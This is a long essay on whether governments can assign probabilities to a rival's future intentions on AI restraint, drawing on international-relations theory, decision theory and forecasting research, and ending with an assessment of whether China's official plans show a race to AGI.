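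His argument also does not support assuming that the rival is hostile. If peaceful states sometimes act tough, toughness is weak evidence of aggression, just as friendliness is weak evidence of peace. A government that cannot be confident that a rival's intentions are good therefore usually cannot be confident that they are bad.

So the argument does not establish Knightian uncertainty, but Rosato later made that stronger claim with the realist John Mearsheimer in *How States Think* (2023). In a passage quoted by the Mises Institute, they write that actors in an uncertain world cannot get the information they need to judge the likely results of their strategies, and they cite Keynes on the lack of any scientific basis for a probability. According to Lawfare's review, they reject the usual account of rational foreign policy, in which states maximise expected utility as Bayesian analysis recommends.

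They think that method suits a world with plenty of reliable data, but that international politics is "information-deficient and uncertain" (quoted in Law & Liberty's *Adding Aristotle to Foreign Policy*). They argue that rational governments instead adopt a credible theory of how the world works and debate it among themselves. But such a theory leads people to expect some outcomes more than others. Rosato ended his brief on China by writing that "great power conflict is destiny". An official who believes him should think China unlikely to match an American pause, because leaders in Beijing who are unsure about Washington will want to keep strengthening their position. The official can therefore draw a rough probability from Rosato's own theory without knowing what Chinese leaders plan.

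Defenders of expected utility sometimes say that people can act as if they knew the numbers, provided the predictions come true. The Mises Institute traces this defence to the economist Milton Friedman. Mearsheimer and Rosato reject it, but their objection does not affect Savage, who recommended using probabilities because they keep a person's choices consistent, whether or not they predict well.

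Rosato's step from uncertainty to competition is also open to question. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein argues that uncertainty often leads an established power to delay confrontation. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate* summarises his reasoning. A government that moves against a rising state at once may sacrifice a great deal to stop a threat that would never have appeared, and it loses the benefits of cooperation in the meantime. In Edelstein's account, governments start to treat the rising state as a definite risk when their view of its intentions changes. Doubts about China's intentions could therefore lead Washington either to act quickly or to wait. AI may strengthen the case for acting quickly, because a government that fears its rival could soon gain a permanent lead has less reason to wait.

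### Risk mixed with uncertainty

To show that the odds have no sound basis, a critic has to attack the likelihoods used to calculate them. Katzenstein and Seybert (2017) do this in *Uncertainty, Risk, Power and the Limits of International Relations Theory*, where they criticize bargaining models of war such as Fearon's. These models assume that the two sides understand the world in the same way, differ only in what they know, and discard bad ideas as information comes in.

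Katzenstein and Seybert find it implausible that people will draw the same conclusions from the same facts, or that experience will weed out bad theories. People have different memories, fears and moral views, and wars and crises are too rare and too different from each other to show which theories are wrong. Updating beliefs is like drawing balls from an urn and noting their colours, but in world politics, they write, the "players are color-blind". Two officials who watch a rival open its data centres may disagree about what this shows about the rival's intentions.

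Katzenstein and Seybert's main example comes from the Cold War. Many American officials believed they and the Soviets shared an understanding that arms control made both sides safer. In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union deployed a nearly automatic system for launching a nuclear strike and kept it secret. A secret system deters nobody, so it made no sense under the theory the Americans thought both sides held. In the 1970s, by contrast, misunderstanding had been useful. Katzenstein and Seybert cite Eric Grynaviski, who found that détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, depended on each side's mistaken beliefs about the other.

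These cases show that assuming a rival shares one's own model can fail badly, but the facts about the Soviet launch system were settled but hidden. A well-placed spy could have reported them, and the report would have been of some use to an analyst who had allowed even a small chance that Soviet planners thought differently. The example is therefore stronger evidence against relying on one model than against assigning probabilities to several.

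Katzenstein and Seybert would keep using probabilities. They think most political situations mix risk and uncertainty, and they divide uncertainty into two kinds. Operational uncertainty concerns known unknowns, and better information may turn it into risk. Radical uncertainty concerns unknown unknowns and can't be turned into risk this way. They add that more information about a known problem may just shift the radical uncertainty elsewhere, as squeezing one part of a balloon makes another part bulge.

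In the *Introduction* to a later book, Katzenstein writes that people sometimes know neither the possible events nor their probabilities, and gives the effects of technologies not yet invented as an example. This suggests a way to sort questions about AI. Whether China would let inspectors into its data centres is an operational uncertainty, because the options are clear and information about them would help. How either country would use a decisive lead is closer to radical uncertainty, because the choice will depend on systems that nobody has built.

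In the same chapter he lists events that surprised him, including the 2008 financial crisis, and admits he had been fairly sure that the Supreme Court would settle the 2024 presidential election. He also recalls that Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of his generation, bet that the Soviet Union would last another century. These surprises show that distinguished scholars are often overconfident. They would be stronger evidence against using probabilities if people who gave cautious estimates had done just as badly.

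### Interests that form along the way

Alexander Wendt, a founder of constructivism, gave reasons to think that a rival's plans may be unsettled as well as hidden. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), he asked readers to imagine two actors meeting for the first time. One makes a gesture, such as advancing or laying down a weapon. The other interprets it and responds, and the first then interprets that response. After enough exchanges, each has settled on a view of the other as an enemy or a friend and formed a matching idea of its own interests. Wendt suggested that people contacted by aliens would not assume in advance that an attack was coming. Whether they felt reassured would depend on what the aliens did, such as sending a single ship with a peaceful message or a thousand ships that destroyed New York.

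In Harsanyi's approach, chance assigns each player a type before the game begins, but if Wendt is right, playing the game helps to create the type. Whether China would exploit American restraint may then depend on how the United States behaves in the years before it offers it.

A forecaster can deal with some of this by making the estimate conditional. She might think there is a 50 per cent chance that China would reciprocate after two years of serious talks, and a 20 per cent chance after two years of new trade restrictions. But suppose her government accepts the lower chance, imposes the restrictions, and finds that China refuses to cooperate. The 20 per cent forecast looks good, but nobody learns whether the 50 per cent forecast was right. The government can be well informed about the intentions its policy helped to produce and still know very little about those China might have formed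 after talks.

Beliefs about how far a rival can change also affect policy directly. According to the Modern War Institute's *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, Edelstein built on earlier research which held that states in relative decline respond to a rising power based on how much they think its intentions can be changed.

The political scientist Dale Copeland replied to Wendt that even if friendly gestures can create friendly interests, leaders still have to work out whether a particular gesture is sincere and whether the friendliness will last. Wendt's argument therefore adds a second difficulty to the one Rosato describes.

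### Policy made by organisations

Rosato places intentions in the minds of a small group of leaders. In a review, Irfan asks whether the intentions of individuals add up to the intention of a state, "and if so, how specifically?" For the philosopher Michael Bratman, a person who forms an intention settles a question, so that she can stop deliberating and plan around the answer. By that standard, a government whose ministries are still arguing over the main question about AI may have no intention yet, only a set of people with different plans. It has formed one when the ministries stop arguing and start writing budgets and orders that take the answer for granted.

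In *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison observed that most analysts explain what a government does by asking what purpose a single rational person would have had in doing it. He set out two other models. In one, government action is the output of large organisations following standard routines. In the other, it results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, stakes and amounts of power, and the bargaining may produce a policy that none of them would have chosen.

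The Soviet missile sites in Cuba illustrate the role of routine. Soviet crews left the sites without camouflage and laid them out in the same patterns as sites at home, although the operation depended on secrecy. An observer who assumed a single planner was in charge might have concluded that Moscow wanted the Americans to see the missiles. Allison argued that the crews built the sites the way they always had, and at home they had never needed to hide them.

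An analyst studying a rival's AI programme could make the same mistake. If a Chinese ministry approves a series of data centres because it approves most such projects, an observer in Washington may take them for part of a national plan to build AGI. Observers in Beijing can misread American agencies just as easily. But routine also helps forecasters. American photo analysts recognised the Soviet sites partly because the crews had built them in the usual pattern. An organisation with settled habits can be easier to predict than a leader with a secret plan, even when the organisation has no overall intention.

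### Three factions and no majority

Bargaining can leave a government without a settled preference even when every official has one. Suppose three equally powerful factions must choose among racing to build the most advanced AI, regulating it at home, and negotiating limits with the rival.

Faction A wants to race. It would accept regulation, but it distrusts the rival too much to negotiate. Faction B worries most about unsafe systems, so it prefers regulation, then negotiation, then a race. Faction C wants to negotiate, but without an agreement it would rather race than regulate, because regulation would slow only its own country.

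| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Race | Regulate | Negotiate |
| B | Regulate | Negotiate | Race |
| C | Negotiate | Race | Regulate |

Factions A and C prefer racing to regulating, so racing wins that vote two to one. A and B prefer regulating to negotiating, so regulating beats negotiating. B and C prefer negotiating to racing, so negotiating beats racing. Whatever the government adopts, two of its three factions prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

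The result then depends on who sets the agenda. Suppose the factions vote on two options, then vote between the winner and the remaining option. If each faction always votes for the option it likes better, the option left for last wins. Faction A, which wants to race, can get its way by arranging a first vote between regulating and negotiating, because regulating wins that vote and then loses to racing.

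Factions that look ahead will vote differently. Under A's agenda, B can see that if regulating wins the first round, it will then lose to racing, which B likes least. B therefore votes with C for negotiating, which then beats racing and leaves A with its last choice.

| First vote | Option held back | Winner if factions vote straightforwardly | Winner if they look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate or negotiate | Race | Race | Negotiate |
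| Negotiate or race | Regulate | Regulate | Race |
| Race or regulate | Negotiate | Negotiate | Regulate |

A foreign intelligence service could know exactly what each faction wanted and still not know what the government would do, because no option is the majority's favourite. Whether the country "really" wants to race would have no answer until someone fixed the order of the votes.

But the cycle is fragile because it depends on C, the only faction that ranks the middle course last. If C came to prefer regulating to racing, perhaps after a frightening accident at home, regulating would beat both other options and the agenda would no longer matter. Disagreement alone does not produce a cycle, so an analyst who wants to know whether a rival's policy is unsettled should look for officials who would choose a race over acting alone.

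Governments also rarely decide such things by majority vote. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected to Allison's bargaining model in 1972, arguing that an American president chooses his senior officials and decides which of them to listen to. A determined leader can overrule two factions out of three. The objection seems stronger for China, where Xi has gathered so much authority, so the three-faction example seems to fit a cabinet or a legislature better than the Politburo.

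A rival ruled by one leader may still have no settled intention. Leaders can be undecided, and busy ones choose mainly among the options their officials present, which gives those officials some power to set the agenda. Leaders can also change their minds or leave office. One-man rule may make a rival's current intention easier to identify, but it may also make later intentions depend heavily on one person's health and judgment.

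Analysts can also try to forecast who will set the agenda. If they give A a 60 per cent chance, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent, and the agenda-setter always gets its first choice, then the chances of racing, regulating and negotiating are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the agenda-setter expects the other factions to vote straightforwardly when they are looking ahead, the chance of racing falls to 54 per cent and regulating to 26 per cent, while negotiating doubles to 20 per cent. The analysts can therefore assign a probability to each policy even though the government has not yet formed an intention.

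To reach an estimate, they have to identify the factions, know how each ranks the options, and have some basis for the 60 per cent. They also have to know what the options are. If a new kind of AI system made possible a fourth policy that none of the factions had considered, the numbers for the other three would be of little help.

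## The case that unformed intentions can still be given probabilities

Analysts who understand a government's factions can give odds on a policy that the government has not yet chosen. In *War and Chance*, Jeffrey Friedman (2019) argues that anyone who recommends a foreign policy already relies on such odds, and that stating those odds improves decisions.

### Odds inside a decision

Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, starts from what it means to support a policy. Nobody can sensibly do so without believing that the chance of success is high enough for the expected benefits to exceed the expected costs. Suppose an official favours offering restraint on AI. She thinks her country would gain 4 units if the rival reciprocated and lose 6 if the rival exploited the offer. With p as the chance of reciprocation, the offer beats doing nothing only if:

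4p > 6(1 − p), so p > 0.6

An adviser may say that nobody can know what the rival will do, but her advice makes sense only if she thinks the chance of a particular action is above 60 per cent. Once she gives a figure, her colleagues can challenge it.

Friedman's main example of a missing number is the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They replied that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". David Gray, the officer who wrote the report, later said they had meant about three in ten. The head of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked, and Kennedy came to believe the chiefs had endorsed it.

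In April 2011, Barack Obama asked his advisers whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and they answered with probabilities. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95 per cent, the agency's deputy director about 60, and teams assigned to be sceptical 30 or 40. Others said around 70 or 80. Obama said the figures had disguised the uncertainty, and treated the question as fifty-fifty. A CIA officer writing under the pen name Heard (2019) reviewed Friedman's *War and Chance* for the agency's journal, and notes that Friedman thinks the estimates pointed to about two thirds. Averaging 95, 60 and the midpoints of the two ranges, 35 and 75, gives 66.

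Bin Laden either lived in the compound or did not, so Obama was uncertain about a hidden fact. The result of the Cuban landing was still undecided when the chiefs wrote their report, so it is a closer parallel to an intention that a rival has not yet formed. An estimate of three in ten would have been just as useful to Kennedy as an estimate about a hidden fact.

An official can try to avoid estimating probabilities by using maximin, which compares options only by their worst results. The online essay *Risk and uncertainty* repeats an argument that this fails. Almost any policy could conceivably end in human extinction, so the worst conceivable results do not distinguish between the options. People who use maximin therefore consider only realistic worst cases, and calling a case realistic means judging that it is not too improbable. This is a good argument that maximin depends on some judgment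 of probability, but the judgment can be crude. An official may be sure that being overtaken in AI is a realistic danger but have no idea whether its probability is 20 or 40 per cent.

Friedman also separates probability from confidence, which is how sound a basis the analyst has for the estimate, much as Keynes separated the direction of evidence from its weight. In earlier work, Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argued that confidence depends on the reliable evidence available, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate would be likely to change with new information. An analyst can therefore say "60 per cent, with low confidence" about a rival's future conduct, and an official who hears this knows that more evidence would be worth waiting for.

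### Whether risk and uncertainty differ in kind

Friedman's argument would fail if some questions had no probabilities. *Risk and uncertainty* argues that no such questions exist. A sharp line between risk and uncertainty would require some probabilities that people know for certain, or some about which they know nothing, and the essay finds no good example of either. Even a die that looks fair may have worn edges, so one in six is an estimate, though an excellent one. Even with a new virus, which writers often cite as a case without probabilities, anyone would think a death toll below a million more likely than one above a trillion, which exceeds the world's population. The essay offers no proof, and its author is more confident that people are never certain of a probability than that they are never totally ignorant of one.

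Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1976, writing, "I do not believe it is valid." Kay quotes the passage in *Radical uncertainty* and disagrees with it. Katzenstein (2025) takes Kay's side in *"An Imaginary Knowledge of the Perfect Truth" Meets the Risk-Uncertainty Conundrum*, calling the attempt to turn uncertainty into risk "a fruitless quest". But as in his work with Seybert, he thinks politics mixes the two, so he objects to using only probabilities.

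The distinction between deep uncertainty and difficult estimation can matter even if no sharp line separates them. No exact height separates a hill from a mountain, but a climber still packs differently for each. Similarly, a forecast about AI may be so poorly grounded that its number is of very little use, even if it is better than nothing.

Vlad Tarko distinguished the two ends of the scale, risk and uncertainty, in a 2013 paper on entrepreneurs, which Nintil's *Jousting with the Knightian knights* summarises. Every probability depends on background assumptions. Risk is the probability an analyst calculates from one set of assumptions, and uncertainty is the possibility that this set is wrong and another would give a different probability. The analyst can weight the sets and average the results, as a Bayesian does with rival distributions, but the weights depend on further assumptions,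 and so would any weights given to those. Tarko concludes that a Bayesian can still assign probabilities but can never remove uncertainty completely.

### False precision

Many critics accept that some actions by a rival are more likely than others but object to giving them numerical probabilities. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, and the economist John Kay complain of "spurious precision". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked how a six-in-ten chance differs from a seven-in-ten chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction.

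Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this by rounding 888,328 forecasts from a tournament to cruder scales. Rounding to three levels, like low, medium and high confidence, worsened error scores by about 12 per cent on average. Rounding to the seven verbal categories that US intelligence agencies recommend worsened them by less than 1 per cent, although the best forecasters' scores worsened by about 6 per cent. The result is strong evidence against phrases such as "we judge" or "moderate confidence", but only weak evidence against a well-defined scale of seven terms. The forecasts were also made an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so they cannot show how finely anyone can judge a rival's intentions several years ahead. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about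 false precision "can be real".

Another worry is that figures will make leaders overconfident, because a guess expressed as a number looks like a measurement. Friedman tested this in survey experiments with more than 600 national security professionals. They became more cautious about risking lives and resources when the probabilities were explicit. They also responded to small differences between estimates, even though many insisted that they would not. That sensitivity helps when the differences reflect real knowledge. But if an analyst's 60 per cent could as easily have been 70, a leader may change course because of noise. Stating the analyst's confidence alongside the figure should reduce this danger.

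Heard's more practical complaint is that Friedman pays too little attention to the politics of policymaking. Existing commitments, infighting between agencies and a leader's personal habits affect decisions. A president who has promised to win the AI race may ignore a good estimate of how China would respond to restraint. These pressures limit what an estimate can achieve, but they don't affect whether analysts can make one.

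### Events without precedent

John Stuart Mill thought probabilities had no real value unless they came from large amounts of reliable data, and no such data exist on whether great powers keep limits on advanced AI. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, mention the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that how unique it looks depends on which events people group it with. One of their examples is whether Iran would comply with the 2015 nuclear agreement. No earlier agreement was quite like it, but governments still had to base policies on what they expected Iran to do.

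In *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty*, a review of King and Kay's book, the science writer Tom Chivers (2020) defends this use of comparison. He explains that a forecaster starts with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, and then adjusts it for the case at hand. By one count there have been two global financial crises in a century, so he would start with a 20 per cent chance of another in the next decade. Pakistan has roughly 32 million households, so he would start with a one in 32 million chance that bin Laden was in any given one.

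The bin Laden example shows how little a base rate may contribute to an estimate. To get from a base rate of one in 32 million households to 60 per cent, the CIA needed evidence about 48 million times as likely if bin Laden lived in the compound as if he did not. Almost all of the estimate therefore came from how the analysts interpreted the tall man who never left the compound.

The estimate for an AI limit could depend heavily on the choice of base rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival has kept eight of its last ten arms control commitments but only four of its last ten trade commitments. An analyst who thinks an AI limit resembles arms control starts at 80 per cent, while one who thinks it resembles a trade deal starts at 40. Some comparison is nearly always available, so Mill's objection does not rule out an estimate. But analysts who choose different comparisons will reach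 different estimates, so unless later evidence is strong, an honest estimate is a range of probabilities.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

King and Kay's deeper objection is that the future may include events that nobody has thought of. They call COVID-19 a classic example. People knew pandemics were likely but did not know enough to estimate the probability that a virus would emerge from Wuhan in December 2019.

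Chivers replies that forecasters can set aside some probability for surprises. In early 2020 one forecasting project gave the four main candidates in Bolivia's presidential election chances of 27, 31, 16 and 23 per cent, and assigned the remaining 3 per cent to "someone else or another outcome". If 3 per cent was too low, he argues, the project misjudged how much to set aside, and forecasters can learn from experience how much is enough.

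This works better for elections than for AI. A forecaster can check how often outsiders won in thousands of past elections. She also knows roughly what an outsider's victory would involve, because somebody would become president. A 10 per cent allowance for "some other response" to an American pause has no such record behind it, and a planner cannot tell from it whether the other response would be harmless or disastrous. Friedman acknowledges that decision scientists treat unknown outcomes separately from unclear probabilities.

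Tarko takes the problem less seriously because real people consider only a small set of possibilities, so a theory of how they decide does not need a complete list. That may be enough to explain why someone starts a business, but it is less reassuring to a government, which will suffer the consequences of the possibilities it leaves out.

A more useful reply is that planners can often group many possibilities together. A rough estimate of the chance of any serious pandemic was enough to show the value of stockpiling masks, even if nobody foresaw the outbreak in Wuhan. Similarly, a government can ask how likely a rival is to abandon an AI limit for any reason, including a new leader, a military crisis or a technical breakthrough nobody has yet imagined.

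### A rival that changes its mind

A simple model can represent all those reasons with one number. Suppose that a rival is either willing or unwilling to accept limits on advanced AI, and that each year it switches from one to the other with probability s. The rival has no settled intention for five years from now, and even its own leaders could not say whether it will be willing then, but the probability that it will be is still easy to calculate.

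Suppose the government is 95 per cent sure that the rival is willing today, and s is 0.20. Out of 100 imaginary rivals, 95 start willing, and 19 of those switch during the first year. Of the five that start unwilling, one becomes willing. That leaves 77 willing rivals, so the forecast for next year is 77 per cent. Its margin above 50 per cent has shrunk from 45 points to 27, which is 0.6 times as large. The margin shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2s, every year:

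P(willing after n years) = 0.5 + 0.45(1 − 2s)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of switching (s) | Willing after 2 years | Willing after 5 years | Willing after 10 years | Willing without a break for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.10 | 79% | 65% | 55% | 56% |
| 0.20 | 66% | 53% | 50% | 31% |
| 0.30 | 57% | 50% | 50% | 16% |

If s is 0.05, today's estimate is still informative after five years. If s is 0.20, the five-year forecast is 53 per cent, so even excellent intelligence about the rival's present plans is almost useless for predicting its intentions that far ahead. But 53 per cent is still a probability. If s were 0.5, next year's intention would be as unpredictable as a coin toss, which is ordinary risk. A rival can therefore be extremely changeable without creating Knightian uncertainty, provided the analyst knows how changeable it is.

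The last column gives the chance that the rival stays willing the whole time, which may matter more for an agreement. A rival that turned against the limit in the second year and came back in the fourth would count as willing after five years, but it might have built a dangerous system in between. With s at 0.20, the chance of five unbroken years is 31 per cent, which is far from even odds and would be useful to a planner. High changeability makes it hard to predict which side a rival will be on in a particular year, but easier to predict that it will change sides at some point.

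The formula assumes that the rival is as likely to switch in one direction as in the other, so every forecast drifts towards 50 per cent, whatever the rival is like. That is a strong claim about the rival, even though it looks neutral. Suppose a willing rival turns unwilling with probability a each year, and an unwilling one turns willing with probability b. The forecast probability that the rival is willing then drifts towards b ÷ (a + b). If a is 0.05 and b is 0.15, a forecast that starts at 95 per cent is still 82 per cent after five years. If the two figures are reversed, it falls to 48 per cent. Using 0.10 in both directions would give 65 per cent for both rivals.

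The model also assumes that the rate stays the same every year, regardless of what the rival has done before. In practice, a limit that has lasted ten years may be harder to abandon, because officials have built careers and inspection agencies around it. A change of leader may concentrate most of the danger in a single year. If Wendt is right, the rate also depends on how the other government behaves.

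### When the rate itself is uncertain

If the analyst knows only that s lies between 0.05 and 0.30, her five-year forecast ranges from just over 50 per cent to 77 per cent. The chance that the rival stays willing throughout ranges much more widely, from 16 to 74 per cent.

She could try to reduce the first range to a single number by treating every value of s as equally likely, which gives 58 per cent. She could equally well use the average time between the rival's switches, which is 20 years at a rate of 0.05 and just over three years at a rate of 0.30. Treating every average time in that range as equally likely gives 66 per cent. Both methods are meant to favour no possibility over another, yet their results differ by eight percentage points. Tarko would say that her choice of method is one of the further assumptions on which her number depends.

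History can narrow the range, though slowly. Suppose the rival reversed its position twice in 20 comparable years. The chance of seeing exactly two reversals would be 19 per cent if s were 0.05 and 14 per cent if it were 0.20, so the record hardly distinguishes between those values. It does count against 0.30, which would produce exactly two reversals only about 3 per cent of the time. Even this assumes that the 20 years are comparable and that the analyst has counted the reversals correctly. A government may have changed its mind in private and changed it back without anyone abroad noticing.

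Uncertainty about the rival's future intention becomes more Knightian as the analyst's basis for estimating s gets weaker. If she has a long record of similar decisions, she faces something close to risk. If the record contains two reversals and people dispute what counts as a reversal, she has a range for s, and someone has to decide how to make choices given that range. If she has no relevant record and no theory of why the rival changes, almost any forecast is defensible, and writing it as a percentage adds little.

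The list of states can also be incomplete. A government might remain willing to keep a limit but become unable to, perhaps because it has lost control of a company or a military unit. If this loss is permanent and has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within five years is about 10 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the five-year chance is 41 per cent. The rival's past reversals would not help the analyst choose between these rates, because in all of them the government could still carry out its decisions.

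## Whether doctrine predicts what China does on AI

Since 2017, the Chinese government has published plans for AI with goals and dates. Analysts can compare those plans with what happened next. They can also check whether the plans show that China means to reach AGI before the United States, as many people in Washington assume.

### A judgment without a probability

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote in its annual threat assessment that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, repeated the judgment to the House intelligence committee on 19 March without giving it a probability (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). She did qualify her judgment about Taiwan, saying that China "likely prefers" to set the conditions for peaceful reunification.

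A year earlier the agencies did attach a probability to their judgment on AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI (2025), wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy for taking over the American position as the most influential country in AI by 2030. Under the agencies' analytic standards, that phrase means at least 95 per cent. Readers of the public version cannot tell whether the probability was later dropped because analysts now take the aim for granted, because they have become less sure, or just to shorten the text.

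It is also unclear what leadership in AI means. A country could lead by building the most capable models, having the most users abroad or getting the most out of AI in its factories, and in 2030 different countries might be ahead on each. The agencies' passage on AI mentions China's talent, data, funding and drive for adoption, but not AGI.

They are more careful about Taiwan, where they assess China's current plan separately from its lasting aim. The aim is unification, which Beijing says it must achieve as part of "national rejuvenation" by 2049. They think Chinese leaders do not now intend to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable. They treat the use of force as an open decision, which they expect to depend on the readiness of China's military, politics in Taiwan and whether the United States would intervene. The public assessment gives only China's aim for AI, but an account like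 the one on Taiwan would let an official ask what might change China's mind.

### The State Council's goals for 2030

The date in the American judgment matches the one in the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. In the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *Full Translation*, the plan has three steps. China would keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan at the first step, 400 billion at the second and 1 trillion at the third.

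None of these objectives mentions the United States. China could hardly come first without displacing the United States, which was ahead, so the agencies' wording is a fair inference about the result. But it also suggests a motive that is not in the objectives. A government that wants to be first for the sake of its economy has more reason to accept a limit that binds both countries than one that mainly wants to bring the United States down.

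Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and said developed countries were trying to seize the initiative. It also hoped AI would revive economic growth, help care for an ageing population and maintain social stability. It admitted China lagged in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips. Competition was one of several reasons for the plan, and the text does not show how much each one mattered.

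DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written by some of the plan's translators, warns that the plan is full of vague and grandiose ambitions but finds real signals in it. Later events support both points. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that by early 2026 Chinese models had overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. That fits the plan's target of leading in some technologies by 2025. But such a vague target is easy to meet, and meeting it is better evidence of China's capabilities than of its intentions.

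The plan followed events as well as shaping them. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that China's big technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets. The plan can still help with forecasting, because a government that endorses what its companies are already doing will probably go on supporting it. But an analyst who credits the plan with everything that followed will overestimate how much Beijing controls.

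The plan was a poorer guide to particular projects and companies. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate on whether China was racing to AGI. The sceptic pointed out that China's much-publicised AI megaproject had cost only $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that neither government knew much about what the start-up DeepSeek was achieving before its model became famous in January 2025. Graylin, who spent decades building technology businesses in China, also thinks commercial rivalry led Chinese companies to release their models openly. Alibaba, for example, wanted cloud customers, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers.

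The State Council had listed open-source sharing among its principles in 2017, so a careful reader might have expected some of this. But it also listed many other principles, and nobody could have worked out from them which company would give away its best model, or when.

### One term, two meanings

The argument over AGI starts with translation, because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. An analyst who finds the term in an official document may read it as a plan to match the human mind when the drafters meant more flexible software.

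Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, makes the strongest case that Beijing is pursuing AGI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025) traces the goal back to the 2017 plan, which lists AGI as a research topic. It then follows the goal through a state-backed AGI institute founded in Beijing in 2020, measures the city adopted in 2023, and programmes in Anhui, Inner Mongolia and Shanghai. In Johnson's account, the State Council made AGI part of national planning in August 2025, when it issued its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, meant to spread AI through the whole economy.

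In the opinions, the State Council called for foundation models for science, companies built around AI from the start, and AI agents in public administration, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson denies that this emphasis on applications means Beijing is indifferent to AGI. He thinks the government is pursuing two goals that support each other. In his view, wide use of AI brings growth and legitimacy, while frontier breakthroughs give China technology that no foreigner can withhold.

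That is a plausible strategy, but the opinions are weak evidence for the AGI half of it. None of the phrases Johnson quotes from them contains the term AGI. He calls the capabilities "AGI-adjacent", but a government interested only in better factories and hospitals would also want most of them. He reads Xi Jinping similarly. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore the uncharted frontiers of AI, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, to seize the advantage in the field. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and treats the 2025 remarks as a tacit endorsement.

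When Chinese leaders did use the term AGI, officials often gave it a modest meaning. The Politburo spoke of developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that an article in *People's Daily* soon contrasted it with specialised AI, which suggests the leaders meant systems that could do several kinds of task. The industry ministry then offered funding for "AGI" alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described involved data centres with 1,024 AI chips, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

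The evidence changed in March 2026, when China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's blueprint for 2026 to 2030. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reports that the draft called on the country to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This claim conflicts with Johnson's reading of the 2017 plan only if the term meant the same thing in both years.

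Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the term's meaning has changed. Qian thinks it was safe to read it as general-purpose AI in 2017, but the drafters of the new plan mention general-purpose models separately, in the next sentence, using a different term. This is good evidence that they now mean something more ambitious. It also supports Johnson, who five months earlier had called AGI an explicit policy goal when many analysts thought Beijing cared only about applications.

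To "explore" paths towards AGI is a much smaller commitment than to build it, and the sentence contains no target, deadline or budget. The draft plan mentions AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages. By Kang's word counts AGI would be a minor interest, while Doshi's ranking of documents would give weight to its appearing in a five-year plan at all. On either method, the plan shows that Beijing has taken up AGI as a subject for research, but not that it expects AGI soon.

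### Money, chips and the missing national project

Analysts who distrust official language can look at how China spends its resources. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts a Chinese strategy of long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Brookings describes China as racing to make models cheaper to run, to get people around the world using them, and to put AI into cars, phones and robots. Johnson would reply that none of these efforts rules out a race to AGI, so both sides can find support in this evidence too.

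| Evidence | For a race to AGI | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Official texts | The five-year plan names AGI, and Xi has called for China to seize the advantage in AI | Beijing wants to "explore" AGI, while its concrete targets mostly concern applications |
| Budgets | Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, and Alibaba 380 billion over three | Much of the bank's money is for robotics, new materials and other industries, and American companies spend far more |
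| Chips | A state fund worth $47 billion supports domestic chipmaking | Chips were scattered across many small clusters in early 2025, and Beijing limits imports of better ones |
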